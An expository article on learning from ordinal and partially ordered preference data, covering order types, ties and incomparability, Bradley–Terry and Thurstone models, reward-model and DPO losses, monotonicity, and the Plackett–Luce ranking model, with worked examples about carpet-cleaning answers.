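# Learning preferences from ordinal and partially ordered feedback

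## What ordinal and partially ordered preference data are

Preference learning is machine learning from data about which options people prefer. These data can be quantitative, such as a degree of utility for each option, or qualitative, such as an order among the options (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024, *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*). Much real data is qualitative, because a person reports that one option is better than another but gives no usable measure of how much better. Such feedback is ordinal, whereas feedback is cardinal when the size of a difference also has meaning.

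Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet and gets three answers. Answer A is correct, includes a warning to test a hidden patch first, and is a full page long. Answer B is also correct, but it is only two sentences long and omits the warning. Answer C is to use bleach, which ruins wool. A researcher can collect people's judgments of these answers in several forms. In the table, A ≻ B means that the judge finds A better than B, and A ∼ B means that the judge finds them about equally good.

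| Form | What a judge might report | What the report establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | "A is better than B" | A ≻ B, and nothing about C |
| Full ranking | "A, then B, then C" | A ≻ B and B ≻ C, hence A ≻ C |
| Top choice | "A is the best of the three" | A ≻ B and A ≻ C; B against C stays open |
| Tie | "A and B are about equally good" | A ∼ B |
| Graded answer | "A is slightly better than B" | A ≻ B, with a strength from an ordered list |
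| Partial order | "Both beat C, but I can't rank A against B" | A ≻ C and B ≻ C; A and B stay unordered |

Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" are still ordinal because they have an order but no defined size. "Much better" could mean a difference twice as large as "slightly better", or twenty times as large.

Choosing A as the best of three answers implies two pairwise comparisons, A ≻ B and A ≻ C, but it can provide information that separately collected comparisons don't, because one person weighs all three answers at once. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proved that best-of-three choices can identify correlations between the values of different options, such as whether people who like A a lot also tend to like B, while pairwise comparisons cannot.

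### Total, weak and partial orders

Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as good as Y". The standard kinds of order, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) tabulates, differ in which of these properties they have:

- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Completeness: for any two options, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both).
- Antisymmetry: X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X hold together only if X and Y are the same option. This rules out ties.

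A total order has all three properties, so it ranks every two distinct options one way or the other. A weak order is a ranking with ties: it is transitive and complete but need not be antisymmetric. A partial order is transitive and antisymmetric but need not be complete, so it may leave some pairs unordered. (In all of them each option is at least as good as itself.)

Order theorists draw these relations as Hasse diagrams, which are explained in *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (Mesinga Mwafise, 2024). In the version below, better options are higher. A line joins two options when one is better than the other, unless transitivity already implies that relation.

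```
Total order        Weak order        Partial order

     A               A ~ B             A     B
     |                 |                \   /
     B                 C                  C
     |
     C
```

There are 6 total orders, 13 weak orders and 19 partial orders of three options. For four options, the counts are 24, 75 and 219. If a judge sees a tie between one pair of options and cannot compare another pair, representing both judgments requires a preorder, a more general relation that only has to be transitive and treat each option as tied with itself.

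Raw comparisons may not fit any of these structures. The encyclopedia gives the example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Someone prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. Each judgment is reasonable on its own, but together they form a cycle, so a learning algorithm that outputs a ranking must get at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

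### Ties, incomparable pairs and unobserved pairs

The weak order and the partial order in the diagram contain exactly the same strict preferences, A ≻ C and B ≻ C. They differ only over A and B. A dataset that stores nothing but strict preferences therefore has no entry for A and B in either case, and it has no entry for them if nobody ever compared the two. Three different situations leave the same gap:

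- In a tie, the judge compared A and B and found them about equally good.
- In an incomparable pair, neither A nor B is better, and they are not equally good either. The judge values both thoroughness and brevity and has no rate of exchange between them.
- In an unobserved pair, nobody made the comparison. A might be better, B might be better, or neither.

In principle, a small improvement distinguishes a tie from incomparability. If A and B had exactly the same value, correcting one typo in A would make it the better answer. If the judge instead cannot weigh A's thoroughness against B's brevity, the correction will not settle the choice. In practice the test is less reliable, because a judge who declared a tie may not notice so small a change. The Stanford entry illustrates this with 1,000 cups of coffee, each holding one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference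 between neighbouring cups, so every neighbouring pair is a tie, yet a drinker may clearly prefer the first, unsweetened cup to the last. Ties in real judgments are therefore not always transitive, so a weak order, which requires transitive ties, is an idealisation.

The literature uses "indifference", "incomparability" and "tie" inconsistently. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) treats indifference as information and incomparability as a lack of information. Rebelo de Sá, Azevedo and colleagues (2019) do much the same in *Preference rules for label ranking*. Their example is a voter who cannot compare two candidates because the voter knows neither, and they exclude cases like apples and oranges. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) allows a recorded tie to mean either real indifference or an unknown relation. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) marks pairs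 whose relation is unknown with ∼, the usual symbol for a tie. But a voter who knows neither candidate has not compared them, so that pair is better described as unobserved. More information would probably settle that comparison, but it may never settle whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, the Stanford entry's example of a gap that cannot be resolved.

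The form a judge fills in can confuse incomparability with equivalence or missing data before any analysis begins. *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two* (2006) offers four answers for a pair of options i and j: i is better, j is better, the two are equivalent, or no reported opinion. A win is recorded as 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, equivalence as ½ for each, and a missing opinion as two undefined entries. This coding separates ties from missing judgments, which many datasets do not. But a judge who has studied both options and finds them incomparable must either call them equivalent or abstain.

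When there are many options, some pairs inevitably go unobserved. The number of pairs among n options is n(n − 1)/2, which is 3 for three options, 45 for ten, and 499,500 for a thousand. *Towards quantification of incompleteness in the pairwise comparisons method* (2018) lists several reasons for gaps, including the cost of experts' time, lost data, and evasion, as when a question asks an expert to weigh mortality risk against cost. Evasion is a problem for a learner because the pairs that experts skip are disproportionately the hard ones rather than a random sample of all pairs.

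Ties are common too. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two language models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgments, the median share of ties was 11.4%, rising to 21.1% for nearly even models. *TODO* (2024) found ties in 29.4% of one published set of Chatbot Arena conversations. In UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored the responses, 17.0% of pairs had identical scores, though identical scores are weaker evidence of equality than a judge's decision that neither response wins. These figures don't distinguish responses of equal quality from responses that are incomparable.

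A learner needs to treat ties, unobserved pairs and incomparable pairs differently. A tie is evidence that two options should receive similar scores. An unobserved pair imposes no constraint by itself, but other comparisons may determine its order. For example, if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C by transitivity. An incomparable pair is the hardest to accommodate, because a single score per option cannot represent it when any two numbers are either equal or ordered.

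### Ordinal and cardinal utility

An option's utility is its true value to the person judging it, and a learner never observes it. Economists once treated utility as a measurable quantity of pleasure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure it accurately and argued that social scientists should compare utilities only by order. Ordinal and cardinal utility differ in which changes to the numbers preserve all the information in them.

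An ordinal utility function gives better options higher numbers, gives equally good options the same number, and does no more than that. Any strictly increasing transformation of it serves just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states when such a function exists: on a finite set of options, a preference relation has an ordinal utility function exactly when it is complete and transitive, which is to say when it is a weak order. A cardinal utility function also represents the relative sizes of differences. Only rescaling and shifting preserve those:

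$$u' = a\,u + b, \qquad a > 0.$$

The utilities (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) for answers A, B and C both give the order A ≻ B ≻ C. A judge with either set would return the same ranking and, if there were no errors, the same answer to every pairwise question. Suppose a help desk can send either B or an unchecked draft that will turn out as good as A with probability ¼ and as bad as C with probability ¾. With utilities (3, 2, 1), the draft has an expected utility of ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5, which is less than 2, so the desk should send B. With (100, 2, 1), the draft's expected utility is 25.75, so the desk should send the draft. The draft is the better choice when its chance of being as good as A is above one half in the first case and above about 1% in the second.

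A change that a cardinal scale permits does not affect the decision. For example, multiplying (3, 2, 1) by 10 and adding 5 gives (35, 25, 15). The draft is then worth 20 and B is worth 25, so B is still the better choice.

The same calculation can be run in reverse to measure cardinal utility. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed finding a gamble that a person considers exactly as good as a sure option. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can have utilities 0, ¾ and 1, or 1, 4 and 5. Preference datasets rarely include choices of this kind. Without further assumptions,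 even cardinal utilities do not show whether Cardiff is worth more to one traveller than to another.

### Fitting a model to preferences

Most methods for learning from order begin with a score function $s_\theta(x, y)$, which takes a question x and an answer y and returns a number. Here θ stands for the adjustable parameters, which in a neural network are its weights. Sorting the answers by score gives the predicted ranking. Hüllermeier and Słowiński point out that using numerical scores already involves an assumption, because they make every pair of options comparable and every set of preferences transitive.

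A loss function then measures how badly the current scores fit each judgment. For the judgment A ≻ B, one simple loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (s(A) - s(B))\bigr).$$

The loss is zero when A's score exceeds B's by at least one point, and it grows as the margin falls below that. Suppose the scores start at 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, which is the wrong order and gives a loss of 1.3. The gradient, which is the loss's rate of change with respect to each parameter, gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters. If the two scores were themselves the parameters, a step of size 0.1 would raise A to 0.3 and lower B to 0.4, reducing the loss to 1.1. Training repeats such steps over the whole dataset. In a neural network, each step changes weights that all the answers share, so the scores of other answers change too. This is how the model learns to score answers that nobody has judged. Other losses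 follow the same pattern. The most common one for language models comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one option beats another is the logistic function of their score difference.

A flexible enough model can fit its training data almost perfectly, including the errors, and still do poorly on new data. Researchers therefore hold some pairs back from training and compute pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred option has the higher score. Guessing gives 50%, and no model can reach 100% if judges disagree about the same pair.

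For a full ranking, pairwise accuracy is closely related to Kendall's τ, an older and standard rank correlation. Kendall's τ is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of misordered pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. If the true order is A, B, C and the model predicts A, C, B, it gets two of the three pairs right, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or ⅓. For partial orders, Rebelo de Sá and colleagues recommend the gamma coefficient, which divides the same difference by only the number of pairs that both rankings order, so unordered pairs don't affect the score.

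Pairwise accuracy counts a mistake between the two best options the same as a mistake between the two worst, so search engineers often prefer measures that give extra weight to the top of the list. It is also purely ordinal, so a model with scores (3, 2, 1) and a model with scores (100, 2, 1) have the same accuracy on every set of pairs, even though the help desk would act differently on the two sets of scores.

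### What the model has to rank

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2010), in *Preference Learning*, distinguish label ranking, instance ranking and object ranking, and note that very similar basic techniques can handle all three tasks. In label ranking, the options are a fixed list, and the model predicts their order for each new case. For example, a travel site might use a customer's age and income to predict how they would rank a few types of holiday apartment. Even a short list can produce many different rankings. Rebelo de Sá and colleagues describe a dataset in which 5,000 Japanese respondents ranked 10 kinds of sushi and gave more than 4,900 different rankings.

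Instance ranking starts from items that judges have sorted into ordered classes, such as submitted papers marked reject, weak reject, weak accept or accept. The model must rank new items so that those from higher classes come first.

In object ranking, the training data are comparisons or example rankings, with no classes attached, and the options are open-ended. The model must use the options' features to rank ones that were not in its training data. Search is the classic example. Search engines seldom collect explicit judgments from users, but they can infer preferences from clicks by assuming that a user prefers a page they clicked to nearby pages they skipped. Recommendation on a streaming service can take either form, depending on whether the catalogue is fixed. Surveys and elections usually rank a fixed list. Answers from a language model are open-ended, because almost any text could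 be an option. Their right order also depends on the question, so the score function above takes both x and y.

In language-model training, a reward model fills this role. People, or sometimes other language models, compare responses to the same prompt. Developers fit the reward model to these comparisons so that it can assign a number, the reward, to any new response. They then train the language model to produce responses with high reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons" and recommends judging it by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration (whether its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies) and its effect on the trained system. It advises against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

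Suppose a reward model trained on judgments of the carpet answers gives the scores A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, which the calculations below also use. These scores rank the answers A ≻ B ≻ C. Adding 5 to all three scores doesn't change the differences between them. Doubling the scores keeps the order but widens each gap, and whether the data are enough to distinguish 2, 1, 0 from 4, 2, 0 depends on the probability model that connects scores to judgments.

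## Fitting scores to pairwise comparisons

A judge who compares the same two answers on different days may choose differently, and different judges often disagree. The standard models for pairwise data treat this variation as noise around fixed utilities. Under that assumption, the share of comparisons one option wins against another helps estimate the gap between their scores.

### From noisy utilities to win probabilities

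Suppose each option has a utility u, and at the moment of comparison a judge perceives that utility plus a random error ε. The judge picks the option with the larger total. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = P(u_A + \varepsilon_A > u_B + \varepsilon_B) = F(u_A - u_B),$$

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the errors, ε_B − ε_A. Different error distributions give different models.

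In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone assumed Gaussian errors. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation τ, their difference has standard deviation τ√2. This gives the simplest Thurstone model, with Φ as the standard normal distribution function:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\tau\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The Bradley–Terry model follows from errors with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t)). To find the chance that A wins, multiply the density of A's total at t by the chance that B's total is below t, and integrate over t:

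$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(t-u_A)}\, e^{-e^{-(t-u_A)}}\; e^{-e^{-(t-u_B)}}\, dt.$$

Substituting v = e^(−t) turns this into a simple exponential integral:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{u_A} e^{-v\,(e^{u_A}+e^{u_B})}\,dv = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}} = \sigma(u_A-u_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Substituting the carpet answers' scores of A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0 for the utilities gives P(A ≻ B) = σ(1) = 0.731 and P(A ≻ C) = σ(2) = 0.881. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 would raise P(A ≻ B) to 0.881, so with enough comparisons we can distinguish the two sets, but only because the model fixes the spread of the noise. If the noise were twice as wide, scores of 4, 2 and 0 would predict the same frequencies as 2, 1 and 0 do now. None of this establishes whether a frequency of 0.731 measures how strongly anyone prefers A.

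*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many arguments for the logistic form. One of them concerns how a judge forms an impression. If the impression is an average of many small stimuli, the errors are approximately Gaussian, which gives the Thurstone model. If it is the strongest of many stimuli, the errors follow an extreme-value distribution such as the Gumbel, which gives Bradley–Terry. The two fitted models are usually very similar, so there is no need to settle which assumption is right. For example, a Thurstone model that matches Bradley–Terry at 0.731 for a gap of 1 gives 0.891 for a gap of 2, against 0.881. They differ more in the tails. At a gap of 5, the weaker option wins about 1 comparison in 150 under Bradley–Terry and about 1 in 970 under Thurstone. The logistic form is also easier to compute with. Ernst Zermelo used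 it for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

Both models assume the noise is the same for every pair, which is sometimes clearly false. A careful judge comparing an answer with a copy that has one added typo will pick the original nearly every time, even though the difference in utility is tiny.

### The loss and its gradient

Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed judgments most probable or, equivalently, minimizing the negative log-likelihood. For one comparison with winner w and loser l, this loss is

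$$\ell = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_w} = -\bigl(1 - \sigma(s_w - s_l)\bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_l} = 1 - \sigma(s_w - s_l).$$

A gradient step therefore raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, which is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the opposite result. If the model assigned a probability of 0.881 to A beating C and A wins, each score moves by 0.119 times the step size. If C wins, each moves by 0.881 times the step size, about 7.4 times as far. The Elo system in chess similarly adjusts ratings more after an upset. A surprising result may be a misclick, though, and the gradient is equally large in that case.

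The hinge loss from the previous section, max(0, 1 − (s_w − s_l)), behaves differently. In this table, "step" is how far each score moves per unit of step size.

| Winner's lead before the update | Logistic loss | Logistic step | Hinge loss | Hinge step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The hinge loss has the same gradient with respect to the score gap for every comparison where the winner leads by less than 1, and zero gradient for the rest. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so even a well-predicted win still widens the gap slightly.

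### From win counts to scores

Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four. The most likely gap d between their scores satisfies σ(d) = ¾, so the odds are 3 to 1 and d = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If A wins all four, the likelihood is σ(d)⁴, which keeps rising as d grows, so no finite gap maximizes it.

Other losses give different score gaps for the same shares. The table includes the squared loss (1 − (s_w − s_l))², which some language-model methods use.

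| Share of comparisons A wins | Logistic gap | Hinge gap | Squared-loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 100% | infinite | any gap of 1 or more | 1 |

For a single pair, then, the hinge loss recovers which option wins more often but not how much more often. This makes it reasonable when only a ranking is needed, but poor for predicting how often judges will disagree.

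With more than two options, the logistic fit has a simple description. At the best scores, the upward and downward steps for each option cancel, which happens when every option's observed number of wins equals its expected number:

$$\sum_j c_{ij} = \sum_j m_{ij}\,\sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

Here c_ij is the number of times i beat j, and m_ij is the number of comparisons between them. So the fit depends on the results only through each option's total wins, which links it to the Borda count voting rule.

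Lester Ford gave the condition for finite scores in 1957: however the options are split into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten an option in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from any option to any other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this as necessary and sufficient for a unique finite fit, once a constraint such as "the scores sum to zero" has fixed the scores' overall level. The constraint is necessary because shifting every score by the same amount changes no probability.

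The condition can fail in two ways. If nobody has compared any option in one group with any option in another, the data don't determine how the groups compare, and one group's scores can all shift up or down together without changing the fit. The condition can also fail when comparisons link all the options, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. If judges split over A and B but always reject C, the gap between A and B is finite, but C's score goes to minus infinity. A single win for C would make all three scores finite.

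Regularization removes the problem by adding a penalty for large scores. A common version gives each score a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which adds a term proportional to the sum of squared scores. The fit is then always finite and unique. With a prior variance of 1, four wins in four give a gap of 1.48, and forty wins in forty give 3.18. The penalty also shrinks the gap for three wins in four, from 1.10 to 0.68. When judges are unanimous, the size of the gap therefore depends on the analyst's choice of penalty as well as on the number of wins.

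A finite fit may still be inaccurate if the comparisons are poorly arranged. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) showed that, for d options and n comparisons, the total squared error of the fitted scores is at most a constant times d/(λ₂n). The number λ₂ measures how well the comparisons connect the options. It is small for a long chain in which each option is compared only with its neighbours, because errors accumulate along the chain. Their analysis also requires a known limit on the size of the true scores. Without one, the worst-case error is unbounded, since it takes a huge number of comparisons to distinguish an option that wins 99.9% of the time from one that wins 99.99% of the time.

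### Replacing the table with a neural network

So far, each option has had its own adjustable score. A table of such scores has no value for a response that nobody has compared. Language-model datasets also often contain just one comparison for a given pair of responses. A single comparison doesn't meet Ford's condition, so a table of scores for that pair has no finite fit.

A reward model instead computes the score r_φ(x, y) from the text of the prompt x and the response y. Developers often start from a trained language model and add a final layer that outputs one number. The loss keeps its form:

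$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Its gradient is still weighted by the probability the model gave to the wrong result, but this weight now multiplies the difference between the two scores' gradients with respect to the shared parameters φ. Graded or ranked feedback usually ends up in this form too. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training from human feedback, almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to a chosen and a rejected response.

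Sharing parameters across responses doesn't always keep the fitted scores finite. If some setting of a linear final layer orders every training pair correctly, scaling up its weights always increases the likelihood. Stopping training early or penalizing large weights prevents the weights from growing without limit.

The scores can also be shifted more freely. Every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no prediction, even if the constant differs between prompts. If an answer about carpets has a reward of 3 and a poem has a reward of 2, this is therefore no evidence that the carpet answer is better.

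### Direct preference optimization

A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response. The usual way to train it with a reward model is to maximize the expected reward while limiting how far it moves from a reference model π_ref, typically the model before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

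The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes a difference between them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that one can skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Put both terms under one expectation. The objective becomes

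$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

2. The denominator isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses, and divide by it to get a distribution π*. The objective is now β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Since Z(x) doesn't depend on π, the maximum is at π = π*:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

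3. Solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

4. Insert this into the Bradley–Terry model. Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute, but it is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference. Now replace π* with the model being trained, π_θ, and let the log-ratio h_θ(x, y) be the logarithm of π_θ(y | x) divided by π_ref(y | x). The DPO loss is then

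$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,\bigl(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\bigr)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Suppose A, B and C are the only possible answers, the reference model gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and β = 1. With rewards 2, 1 and 0, Z is 3.14, and the best model gives the answers probabilities 0.471, 0.433 and 0.096. The logs of the ratios of new to old probabilities are 0.86, −0.14 and −1.14. These are the original rewards minus 1.14, so the differences between rewards are unchanged. DPO can therefore use the language model's log-ratios as the scores.

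Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning in tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The surprise weighting seems to be important, because a simpler loss without it could make the model's text degenerate. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that it took some months, until about autumn 2023, for people to find data and settings that worked, and that models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made the method popular.

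The infinite gap also occurs in DPO. If y_w always beats y_l in the data, the loss continues to fall as π_θ(y_l | x) goes to zero, whatever the value of β, so the penalty meant to keep the model near the reference has no effect on the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe this as a tendency to overfit when preferences are deterministic. One remedy, IPO, applies the squared loss to the same difference of log-ratios, and this loss is smallest at a gap of 1. SLiC uses the hinge loss, which is zero once the gap reaches 1. Another weakness of DPO is that it learns from a fixed dataset. According to the theory that Raheja and Pochhi review, it needs data covering whatever the model might produce, whereas reinforcement learning, which generates new responses as it goes, needs coverage only of what the best model would produce.

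### When no set of scores fits

Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain: the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. It follows that a cycle is equally likely in either direction:

$$p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,p_{CA} = p_{AC}\,p_{CB}\,p_{BA}.$$

With scores 2, 1 and 0, both sides are 0.064, so three independent judgments of the three pairs will form a cycle almost 13% of the time even when the model is right. A few cycles among single judgments are therefore not evidence against the model, which fails when the underlying probabilities form a cycle.

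Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 75% of comparisons. If judges compare every pair equally often, all three options have the same number of wins. The fit then gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, so it misses all three preferences.

Unequal numbers of comparisons produce a poor ranking. Suppose judges still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A 75% of the time, but compare A with B 100 times and each of the other pairs 20 times. The fitted scores are A = 0.38, C = 0 and B = −0.38. These scores match the majority preference between A and B but contradict it for the other two pairs. They agree with 85 of the 140 judgments, while the ranking A, B, C would agree with 95. The preferences are the same as in the balanced case, so the ranking comes entirely from the choice of which pairs to compare more often.

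Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the general rule. Let p_ij be the true probability that i beats j, and w_ij the share of comparisons that involve that pair. Then the expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(s_i - s_j)\bigr),$$

where the KL divergence is between the true and predicted distributions of the winner. If some scores reproduce all the p_ij, fitting recovers those probabilities, at least for the pairs that judges compare. If none do, it recovers the closest Bradley–Terry model, where frequently compared pairs count for more.

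To check this, Pukdee and colleagues distorted a synthetic set of preferences so that no scores could reproduce it, without changing the best-fitting scores. The table shows the average error in predicted win probabilities, in percentage points.

| Comparisons | Preferences that fit the model | Distorted preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 8,192 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

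The fitted scores approached the same target in both cases, so more data removed the estimation error but not the error caused by the wrong model.

The paper also identifies a way of collecting data that guarantees Bradley–Terry probabilities. Draw the winner from one distribution of responses, p₊, and the loser independently from another, p₋. The score is then

$$s(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

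or how much more common a response is among winners than among losers. This is useful to know, but it also shows how little a good fit proves. If a developer takes every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one, Bradley–Terry fits perfectly, and the score measures which of the two models probably wrote the text. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail badly when someone makes the winner by editing the loser, as with the copy of answer A that differs by one typo.

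Even if the model is right, there may be too little data to order the options. The paper's bound on accuracy depends on the margin (the gap between true scores) and on connectivity, a generalization of λ₂ that measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. In synthetic experiments, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was poor, but improving connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

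The researchers then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beats the first two datasets despite its smaller margin, which fits the theory but supports it only weakly. There are only four datasets, the winner was trained on the same kind of prompts as the test, and the test labels came from another reward model rather than from people. HH-RLHF also has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but is no more accurate.

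### Does a win always raise the winner's score?

Adding the judgment B ≻ A to the data should raise B's score and lower A's. This property, called monotonicity, has been proved for a table of scores with a Gaussian prior. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) gives the criteria for monotonicity, and *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to repeated comparisons of the same pair.

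When options share parameters, an option's score can fall after it wins comparisons, even in a linear model. Fageot and colleagues give a two-feature example that carries over to the carpet answers. If a model scores each answer as a weight times its number of useful details, and A has two such details, B has one and C has none, then a weight of 1 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Several judges in a hurry then report that they prefer B to A. To favour B, the model must reduce the weight. If the weight falls to −0.5, the scores become −1, −0.5 and 0. B's score has dropped even though B won every new comparison, and B now ranks below C, the advice to use bleach.

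The gap between B and A did move the right way, from −1 to 0.5. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, proved that this holds much more generally. For Bradley–Terry losses, including DPO, adding a comparison with a small weight at a well-behaved minimum of the loss increases the winner's lead over the loser. The winner's own score has no such guarantee. After one small gradient step on the new comparison, the score changes in proportion to

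$$\|\nabla s_w\|^2 - \nabla s_w \cdot \nabla s_l,$$

where the gradients are with respect to the shared parameters. This is negative when the loser's score responds strongly to the same parameters as the winner's. In the carpet example it is 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1.

Bareilles and colleagues also ran DPO on six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback. The chosen response's score rose after some training steps and fell after others, as did the rejected response's. DPO can still learn the preferences when this happens, since its loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. But if both responses become less probable, that probability goes to other responses, and the comparison contains no information about whether those are any good.

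Some models can both generalize and guarantee monotonicity. For instance, Fageot and colleagues proved that monotonicity holds when an option's score is the sum of a score for its category and an individual adjustment, such as a score for a video's channel plus an adjustment for the video. With randomly generated features, their sufficient condition for monotonicity usually held if there were many features per option and rarely held if options far outnumbered features. Giving each option its own adjustment made the condition hold more often. A language model has vastly more possible responses than parameters, and Bareilles and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that any comparison-based method guarantees a higher score for the winner in that setting.

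## Learning from whole rankings

A judge who ranks all three carpet answers compares three pairs at once. Multiplying the three Bradley–Terry probabilities doesn't give the probability of the ranking, because almost 13% of the total probability goes to cycles (such as A over B, B over C and C over A), which no ranking can contain. The usual solution is to model the ranking as a sequence of choices.

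### The Plackett–Luce model

In the Plackett–Luce model, a judge picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on. It rests on an axiom that R. Duncan Luce published in 1959: the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling rankings in R*, give each option a positive "worth", and its chance of being chosen is its share of the total worth on offer. If an option with score s has worth e^s, and the K options are numbered in the order the judge ranked them, then

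$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_k} + e^{s_{k+1}} + \dots + e^{s_K}}.$$

For the carpet answers, with scores of 2, 1 and 0,

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^2}{e^2+e+1} \times \frac{e}{e+1} = 0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486.$$

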